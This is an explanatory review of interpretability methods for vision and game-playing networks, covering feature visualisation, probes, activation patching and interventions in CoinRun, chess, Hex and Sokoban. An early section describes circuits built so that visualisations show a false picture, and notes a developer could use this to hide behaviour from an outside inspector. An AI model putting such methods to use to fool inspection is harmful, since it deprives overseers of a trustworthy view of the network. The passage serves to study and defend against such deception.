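Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built networks whose generated pictures have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. They started with two output units of Inception V1, one for feathers (F) and one for doughnuts (D). They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture from any stage of a search, and connected them as follows:

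B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a number at least as large as any activation of F or D. Suppose k is 100 and an input gives F = 8 and D = 3. If the input is a photograph, B is ReLU(3 − 100) = 0 and C is ReLU(8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A is 8, the same as F. If the input comes from a search, B is 3 and C is ReLU(8 − 100) = 0, so A is 3, the same as D. A therefore detects feathers in photographs, but a search for the input that activates it most produces a picture of a doughnut.

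The classifier was right for 99.49% of images it hadn't trained on. Its task was easy because a search starts from noise and its pictures never look like photographs. With a circuit like this on every output, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers could make the search produce an image of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa, by replacing D with a filter that matched it.

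Another of their methods works without a classifier. They added a term to each unit that is 0 unless the unit's activation rises above the levels photographs produce. Searches usually reach such activations, so the added term determines the picture. This made all 512 units in one layer of another image classifier, ResNet-50, produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

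A developer could do this to a game-playing network to hide something from an outside inspector. The classifier method should work well against pixel searches on Atari networks, because those searches often produce images far from any valid frame. A discrete search that starts from real chess positions and keeps them legal would be harder to detect. The other method works only if the search produces higher activations than occur in play, so an inspector should always compare the final activation with the highest activation in recorded games.

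Real examples don't fully solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues cite a method that changes which real images activate a unit most without changing the unit's synthesised pictures. They also cite later work that manipulates the synthesised pictures by training the network further instead of adding a circuit.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Ordinary training would probably not produce a doughnut circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception V1. They randomly chose ten classes, such as types of animal or object, and synthesised ten pictures for each class's output. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the activations that the synthesised pictures and real photographs produced in each layer. The correlation is 1 if a layer's activations have the same order from weakest to strongest for both inputs, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

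Some correlation is normal even between unrelated photographs, so they rescaled the result:

score = (g − d) / (s − d)

Here g is the average correlation between synthesised pictures and photographs of the same class, s is the average between photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. If s is 0.40, d is 0.20 and g is 0.22, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 means that a synthesised cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

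The scores were roughly 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

An anonymous reviewer asked whether the scores were low because the pictures were unusual inputs. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which contained only objects outside the classifier's 1,000 classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object in these collections still resembled each other more than the synthesised pictures resembled ordinary photographs. An ordinary change of subject matter therefore doesn't explain the low scores, but they may still be low because the synthesised pictures are much more unusual than these photographs.

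Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how networks process natural images, but their measurement does not establish this. The correlation includes every activation in a layer, even those that have no effect on the output under study. Photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, so a picture that showed only what the "aeroplane" output depends on would score lower because it left out the sky. A picture with ten copies of an object would also produce a different map of activations from a photograph with one. The low scores show that the pictures put most of the network in an unusual state, but the output could still respond to them for the normal reasons. A better test would weight each activation by how much it contributes to the output.

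A high score can mislead as well. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs of cows all contain grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would get a high score, although the unit does not respond to the cow.

Because a game has no classes, frames that strongly excite the target can stand in for images of the same class, and frames that don't can stand in for images of other classes. But all frames of one game look alike, so s and d can be close enough to make the score unstable. If s is 0.95 and d is 0.94, a change of 0.01 in g changes the score by 1. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where s and d differed by less than 0.01. For a game, subtracting each activation's average over many frames would also help, because it removes the effect of scenery that every frame shares.

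### What the extremes of a function reveal

The same paper contains a more general argument, based on the fact that activation maximisation finds only the top of a unit's range. Suppose a person knows which inputs excite a unit most and least, and the activation for each. How well can they predict the activation for any other input?

A person who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations can always guess halfway between them for a new input, and will be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any unit and any method, there is a unit with the same two extremes for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The person can't even be sure whether a new input will give an activation closer to the highest or the lowest.

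An example in the spirit of their proofs shows why. Let c be 1 if a frame contains a coin and b be 1 if it contains a buzzsaw, and take two units:

unit 1 = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − b)

unit 2 = 0.1c + 0.9(1 − b)

| Frame | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, no buzzsaw | 1 | 1 |
| Buzzsaw, no coin | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For both units, a search for the highest activation returns a coin without a buzzsaw, and a search for the lowest returns a buzzsaw without a coin. The results therefore don't reveal that unit 1 mainly detects coins while unit 2 mainly detects the absence of buzzsaws. Both units are weighted sums, so this problem can occur even in very simple functions.

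Knowing more about the unit sometimes helps. If the activation is a weighted sum of a single input, the two extremes determine it completely. If the activation changes only slowly with the input, someone who knows its maximum rate of change can sometimes tell which extreme a new input's activation is closer to. Knowing that the unit is convex can at best reduce the guaranteed limit on the error from half the range to a quarter.

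The theorem assumes that the inputs and activations have fixed limits, that the search finds the true extremes, and that the person making the prediction has no other information. It counts a prediction as a failure if it is badly wrong for even one input, which could be a screen of noise that no game would produce. The theorem also describes the worst case, and units like those that defeat a given prediction method might be rare in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, which suggests that many units in a photograph classifier behave roughly as their pictures indicate.

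For a game-playing network, the easiest remedy is to use information beyond the generated picture. One frame with both a coin and a buzzsaw is enough to tell the two units apart. A list of the strongest real examples may not help, because the theorem can be extended to cover those too.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether people find simpler units easier to interpret, as the theory would suggest. Across 84 units of Inception V1, people did better when the search changed direction less in its first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36 with the size of the change). They did not do better when the whole search path was straighter, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

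### The case for synthesised pictures

Real photographs may have had an unfair advantage in Borowski's experiment because the test images were also real photographs. Borowski and colleagues consider this the right test because people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. Their argument is even stronger for games, where the agent usually receives only frames that the game can draw, but it is weaker for predicting how an agent will behave in new levels or when an attacker tampers with its input.

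Nguyen and colleagues argue that real images can leave the cause of an activation unclear, and that the dataset may not contain the images needed to identify it. They add that generating images by search doesn't require the training data, which may be unavailable. Zimmermann and colleagues found that generated images had little practical advantage in identifying causes, at least for networks that take photographs as input. This finding doesn't affect the other two arguments.

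*Feature Visualization* described the method as one building block that would never give a complete understanding alone. Despite the title of *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues also consider generated pictures useful for exploring a network, but they recommend combining them with real examples and not relying on them to confirm a hypothesis. Such and colleagues used both generated pictures and real examples to study the Ape-X submarine unit.

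### Evidence from newer methods

The method in *VITAL* is a direct attempt to keep the network in a normal state. It matches a generated picture's activations in several layers to those of real images. *VITAL* reports how often pictures made for ResNet-50's outputs received the intended label from ResNet-50 itself and from CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text.

| Method | Correct according to ResNet-50 | Correct according to CLIP |
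|---|---|---|
| Search from *Feature Visualization* | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | – | 69% |

The low figures for the older search are surprising, because it is designed to raise the output for the intended label. The developers attribute the low figures to irrelevant features in the pictures that mislead the classifier. With DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations, a classifier can recognise every picture generated from it while another model fails to recognise most of them.

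In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's pictures as better matches for the intended word and for real examples, and described them more accurately without hints. The ratings against real examples are weak evidence of accuracy because VITAL uses similar images as a guide. Unlike Borowski's experiment, none of these three tasks asked people to predict a unit's response to a new image. The developers report that VITAL also did best in another study where people chose between options.

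In the layer before the output, VITAL's pictures of five dog breeds produced activations near the middle of those produced by photos of real dogs of the same breed. This is encouraging, but VITAL optimizes its pictures to match real activations, so it should do well on any such comparison. A stricter test would use only layers that were not matched.

*Probing the Probes* reports synthesised pictures for six concept directions, including "boat" and "cat", in an image network. The pictures showed exaggerated features of the concepts and agreed with the strongest real examples. Probes trained in two different ways also gave largely similar pictures. The two kinds of probe may have found nearly the same directions, or the pictures may be too crude to show the difference.

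### Four checks for a game-playing network

No published study of a game-playing network seems to have run all of these tests on its generated pictures, though several ran a test similar to one of them.

The layer-by-layer score is a sensible first check because it needs no participants and little computation. The researcher records activations for the generated frames, for real frames that strongly excite the target and for real frames that don't, then calculates the score for each layer before the target. A low score in the first layer suggests noise or colours that the game never shows. The CoinRun researchers' penalty on first-layer activations addressed this problem but didn't measure it. Feeding a picture back into the network, as Such and colleagues did, confirms only that the search worked. Frames from a generator will tend to score well whatever the unit detects.

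The search should also be run from several starting points, including real frames as well as noise. Rupprecht and colleagues came closest to this check in a game, generating several samples for each Atari game. Even results that agree can mislead. For example, Geirhos's altered ResNet-50 gave the same false picture when the search started from a photograph.

Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of the picture comes from the method itself. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used a more gradual version to check saliency maps. It replaced the trained weights with random ones one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, and measured how much the map changed. Randomising the final layer alone brought the map's correlation with the original below 0.5, so the map did depend on what the network had learned. For a picture of a hidden unit, only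 randomising the layers up to that unit can change the result, because later layers don't affect the search.

Among the game studies, Rupprecht and colleagues came closest to this check, by accident, with the DQN that had failed to learn Montezuma's Revenge.

The last check is to have people predict activations on real game states that they haven't seen. One group sees the generated pictures, one sees real examples and one sees nothing. A fourth group should see generated pictures for a different unit, to test whether people just choose whichever frame looks more eventful. For an Atari network, the four frames of each input should play as an animation so people can see movement. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 68% accuracy, at the 5% significance level, would take about 560 answers per group, and more if each person gives many answers.

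In their user studies, Olson's and Huber's groups asked people about whole agents rather than about the activation of a unit. The rule-based test from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* is an alternative that needs no participants. That paper bases its rules on real positions, but the same test would work for a generated position, as long as the researcher writes down the rule before looking at any real positions that activate the unit.

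## Testing whether the network uses the concept in play

A picture can pass all four checks even if the network's later layers don't use what it shows. To test whether they use it, a researcher has to change something and see whether the agent plays differently.

### From a picture to a prediction

Suppose the pictures for a unit in a Seaquest agent show the player's submarine. Saying that the unit detects the submarine implies nothing about play, so the researcher needs a more specific prediction to test, such as that switching the unit off will make the agent collide with enemies more often but surface for air as often as before. The researcher should write the prediction down before the test, because almost any change in play is easy to fit to a picture afterwards.

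The researcher can then change the game, the activations or the weights. Deleting a buzzsaw from the game shows whether the buzzsaw affects play by any route. Editing a chess position by concept backpropagation also changes the game, as would lowering the oxygen meter in Seaquest. Changing activations or weights shows whether one direction affects play.

The test also has to measure what should stay the same, since an edit that makes an agent hit buzzsaws might have made it worse at everything. It helps to make an equally large change in an unrelated direction and check that the agent still avoids buzzsaws. Another useful comparison is to hide the object from the network completely. If f₀ is the original failure rate, f₁ the rate after the edit and f₂ the rate with the object hidden, then

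share of the full effect = (f₁ − f₀) / (f₂ − f₀)

A share near 1 means the agent is barely able to avoid the object without that direction. A share near 0 means either that the agent doesn't use the direction or that it has a backup way to avoid the object.

### Removing the buzzsaw direction

The CoinRun researchers ran such a test on two of the directions they had found by factorising each activation's contribution to the value output. One direction responded to buzzsaws and the other to enemies moving left. For each, they edited the next layer's weights so that the layer no longer received any input along that direction.

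Let a be the activations at one position on the screen and v the direction. The edit uses the projection

Pa = a − (v·a)v / ‖v‖²

which subtracts the part of a that lies along v. For example, if v = (0.8, 0.6) and a = (2, 1), then v·a is 2.2 and ‖v‖ is 1, so the projection leaves (2, 1) − (1.76, 1.32) = (0.24, −0.32). The product of this remainder with v is zero. The next layer multiplies its input by weights W, and since W(Pa) = (WP)a, replacing W with WP removes the direction for good. The researchers' directions were close to single channels, so the edit nearly amounted to cutting one channel's connections to the next layer.

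They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

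Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the number of levels lost to buzzsaws from 37 to 1,276. Levels lost for other reasons went from 36 to 29, which could easily be chance. The second edit changed the same layer in the same way but left the number of buzzsaw failures unchanged, so general damage to the layer can't explain the first result.

The second edit was less precise, because it also raised the number of levels lost to enemies moving right, from 12 to 97. The researchers point out that enemies can turn round, so the agent may fail to notice an enemy moving left and then collide with it after it has turned right. This seems plausible, and checking which way those enemies were moving a few frames earlier would test it.

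The last row of the table gives the full effect of not seeing buzzsaws. By the formula above, the edit produced (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37), or about 39%, of the rise in failures. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the edit raised the share to about 50%, and the researchers could not raise it further without harming the agent's other abilities. As a share of failures, the 39% may understate how much the network normally relies on the direction, because an agent with several weak signals may perform well until most of them are gone.

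The extra collisions after the edit also showed that the buzzsaw direction affects the network's moves. The search for directions couldn't show this, because it found the buzzsaw direction through its contribution to the value output, which estimates success but doesn't choose the moves. The researchers reported no such edit for the coin direction.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the role of the coin by moving it. They trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

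An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents would miss a coin they couldn't see. The agents missed visible coins somewhat less often, so the coin probably had a little influence on their moves. Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when even 2% of their training levels had it in a random place.

The researchers also compared the value output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

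They then made the wall at the end permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through it to the right. An agent that moved towards high value would have stayed just before the wall, where the value was highest, or turned back. In agents of this type, the value output guides training, while a separate policy output chooses the moves. In place of the coin, the value output had learned a position next to a wall, and the policy output had learned a direction of travel. A feature's contribution to the value is therefore not a reliable guide to what the agent pursues.

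The same design can separate two properties of an object. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to pass through the red line on the way. The top examples for a unit that detected the goal during training would all have shown a yellow diagonal line, so they could not have revealed that colour mattered more than shape.

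### How a coin can fill the top examples

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), a blog post about an early version of these experiments, jbkjr and Langosco found that the CoinRun researchers' own network also ignores a moved coin. This network has a direction whose top examples clearly showed coins, and coins in ordinary levels also appeared to raise its value output. When jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin, it generally no longer raised that output.

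They also repeated the search for directions using levels where the coins had been moved. Several of the new directions had many coins among their top examples, but some of these coins appeared with buzzsaws or coloured ground. None of the directions seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. jbkjr and Langosco call these results somewhat inconclusive.

Jacob Hilton, who led the original CoinRun study, offers part of an explanation in a comment under the post. He points out that a list of top examples contains only the most extreme frames, so coins can appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins only a small weight. He mentions a direction from his study labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All of its top examples contained buzzsaws, but during play it often responded to platforms without them.

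Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direction's activation is p + 0.1b, where p is 1 if a platform is in view, b is 1 if a buzzsaw is in view, and each is 0 otherwise. A platform alone gives 1, a buzzsaw alone gives 0.1, and both together give 1.1. If a few hundred recorded frames contain both, the twenty frames with the highest activation will all show a buzzsaw, even though it adds only a tenth as much activation as the platform.

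This may not be the whole reason the moved coin lost its effect on the value. Hilton suggested measuring whether the original coin direction is less active when the coin is in an unusual place, or whether it is equally active but later layers give it less weight. He expected a mixture of the two. He also noticed that the test levels came from a newer version of CoinRun without the squares that show the agent's speed, so they were unusual for the original network in more ways than the coin's position. This doesn't affect the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on the newer version.

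Even a perfect coin detector might not affect the agent's route. During training, running right always led to the coin, so the agent could collect it without using the detector. Hilton agrees that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

### Reading AlphaZero's concepts

People have already named many concepts in chess and similar games and written programs that compute them, so researchers can test for many of them. McGrath and colleagues trained probes for the parts of Stockfish's evaluation and for 116 concepts of their own. They used positions from 100,000 human games and repeated the measurements at every main layer and at many points in training.

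Many concepts became easier to read in AlphaZero after about 32,000 of its million training steps, around the time its choice of opening moves was changing rapidly. This timing would be expected if the network had begun to use the concepts, but general improvement could have caused both changes.

In well-trained networks, the probes for threats and for material imbalance were most accurate at an early layer and much less accurate later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. So a probe or a picture made for the last layer alone would miss these concepts, and an intervention on them would have to take place early.

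McGrath and colleagues also looked at the 0.05% of positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to predict the outcome. The researchers had fixed the cutoff in advance and this was the first case they tried, so the pattern is unlikely to come from selective reporting. It is good evidence that the network encodes the possible capture, but it doesn't show that this information changes AlphaZero's moves.

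### Comparing probes with play in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues combined probes with tests of behaviour to study an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. In Hex, two players fill the cells of a board, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. One of the game's concepts is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player connects the stones by filling the other.

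For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for the probes. Boards without the concept had the same number of stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered. As a control, they trained other probes on boards whose cells they shuffled in the same way on every board, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns.

The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept, on which the agent could win only by using that concept. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two empty cells between the bridged stones, and the agent loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help a player connect stones.

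The agent did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter which player fills them. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on these cells in 25% of the tests. The probes were also less accurate for this concept. Training may not have rewarded the agent for learning it, since a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided.

Lovering and colleagues ran both kinds of test at 21 points in training. Behaviour began to improve before the probe results did. This early improvement may have come from the agent's tree search, which can find the winning reply by trying out moves, rather than from the network using concepts before it encoded them. The search began to pass the tests before the policy network did, and the researchers think that the search discovered the concepts and the network learned them by imitating it. Tests of whether a network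 uses a concept should therefore be run with the search switched off.

In every test for connecting patterns, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, so an agent could in principle pass by following a general rule of interrupting such chains. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they did not test whether mistakes in recognising a concept lead to mistakes in using it. Finding both a readable concept and the right behaviour in one network does not show that the concept causes the behaviour.

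### Chess960

A rule change can show whether a probe has found a concept or only something that usually accompanies it. In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* used this variant to test an 18-layer chess network. The researchers took standard positions from a collection of 1,500 and had experts label 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts.

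They trained three kinds of probe. The table gives the accuracy of the best kind, which uses a direction with few nonzero entries. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Concept | Standard chess only | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
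| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

The study describes the drop from the first column to the second as 10–20%, and concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than understanding. But across the three kinds of probe, the drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only 4 of the 18 reach 10.

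The conclusion also doesn't follow from the drop. A probe trained on standard positions may have learned to rely on something that accompanies knight outposts only in standard chess. It would then be less accurate on Chess960 even if the network represents outposts the same way in both games. Probes trained on Chess960 alone often did even worse, which the researchers find counterintuitive. Those probes had only 40 examples of each concept to learn from, which could explain their low accuracy without any difference in the network.

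Accuracy also fell with depth, from a peak of 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. The study takes this as a sign that the network's later processing is alien to human thinking. McGrath and colleagues' explanation for similar drops in AlphaZero would also fit: by then, the network may have already used the information, or may hold it in another form. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it measured only what probes can read and didn't change any activations.

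### Patching activations in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports experiments that changed activations to test whether Leela's network, without any search, uses information about its own later moves to choose the next one. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

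In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't reach h4 until White's next turn.

To test this, they used activation patching. They made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra piece, that altered Leela's top move. They ran the network on the altered position and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the original position, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered position. If this lowers the probability of the correct move, the original activations on that square contained information the network used to choose it.

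The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The small changes also had to affect Leela's choice much more than the weaker network's. These criteria steered the test towards abilities the weaker network lacked.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among squares with no special role averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% down to 37%. This comparison is strict because it compares one square chosen in advance with the most influential of about 61 others.

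*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* also traces one route the information takes. Leela's layers contain attention heads, which use a weight for each pair of squares to copy information between them. One head in the twelfth layer often copied information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers set the weight for that pair of squares to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero instead had a much smaller effect.

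Patching replaces everything on a square at once, so it shows where important information is but not what it represents. To find that out, the researchers trained a probe, which predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. Together these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions.

It is less clear how often Leela looks ahead. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because Leela had sacrificed a piece there. This happened in only 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices. The researchers claim only that Leela looks ahead in certain positions.

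### Redrawing a plan

An intervention is more convincing if it makes the agent do something new and specific than if it just makes the agent play worse. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports an intervention of the first kind on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them.

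Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations, for each square, from which side the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' outputs show the agent's intended route. The researchers then added the probes' direction vectors to the activations on chosen squares so that the arrows marked a different route, and found that this could steer the agent along it. The arrows describe the agent's plan and can be used to predict its moves, and changing the plan tests that prediction directly.

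In another example, Jiao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the relevant features in Maia-2, and the network's moves improved. Their comparison with random features is an important control because it helps rule out the possibility that any change of that size would reduce the network's blunders.

### When the intervention itself is abnormal

Generated pictures can mislead because they put the network into states that never occur in play, and interventions can mislead for the same reason. McGrath and colleagues note that changing the activations used to detect a concept may give the rest of the network a combination it has never processed, producing incoherent results.

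In the buzzsaw example, the projection turned the activations (2, 1) into (0.24, −0.32). The layer never produces negative activations in play, so the next layer would receive an abnormal input. The CoinRun edits largely avoided this problem because their directions were close to single channels. Setting the buzzsaw channel to zero gives the next layer roughly what it receives on a level without buzzsaws. That input is still somewhat inconsistent, because the network's other detectors still respond to the buzzsaw.

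Patching has a similar weakness. The patched activations come from a real run of the network, but after patching, one square reflects a different position from the other 63. Patching ordinary squares in Leela creates the same kind of mixture and had much less effect, which suggests that the mixture alone does not explain the larger effect of patching key squares. This comparison does not fully settle the matter, because the activations on ordinary squares may hardly differ between the two positions, so patching them would change little.

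The pattern of results is usually the better evidence that an edit hasn't just made the network's processing incoherent. Incoherent processing should harm many abilities at once, but the buzzsaw edit didn't worsen the agent's record against enemies. It should also rarely improve play or lead an agent along a chosen route, but strengthening the right features improved play in Maia-2, and edits in Sokoban led the agent along a chosen route.

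Even a precise and useful change can come from a pathway that the network never uses in play. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(d − 2), where d is the activation along some direction, and d never exceeds 1.5 in recorded games. The unit is always off in those games, but adding 3 to d switches it on and may change the move in a consistent way. To catch this, the researcher can keep d within its recorded range, and can also set d to zero to see whether anything changes. Setting d to zero can miss a direction that the network does use, because a backup detector can hide the loss, as the network's other buzzsaw detectors partly did.

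Changing the game position instead keeps the network's internal processing intact, but it isn't always possible to change one concept at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from an attacking piece. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

A changed game can also be abnormal. The agents that ran past the moved coin had never seen a coin in the middle of a level, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the coin in its usual place beside the wall. The value measurements cover that case, since the coin made no difference to the measured value at the end of the level either. A matching test for the moves would remove the coin from the end of ordinary levels and check whether the agent still runs to the wall.
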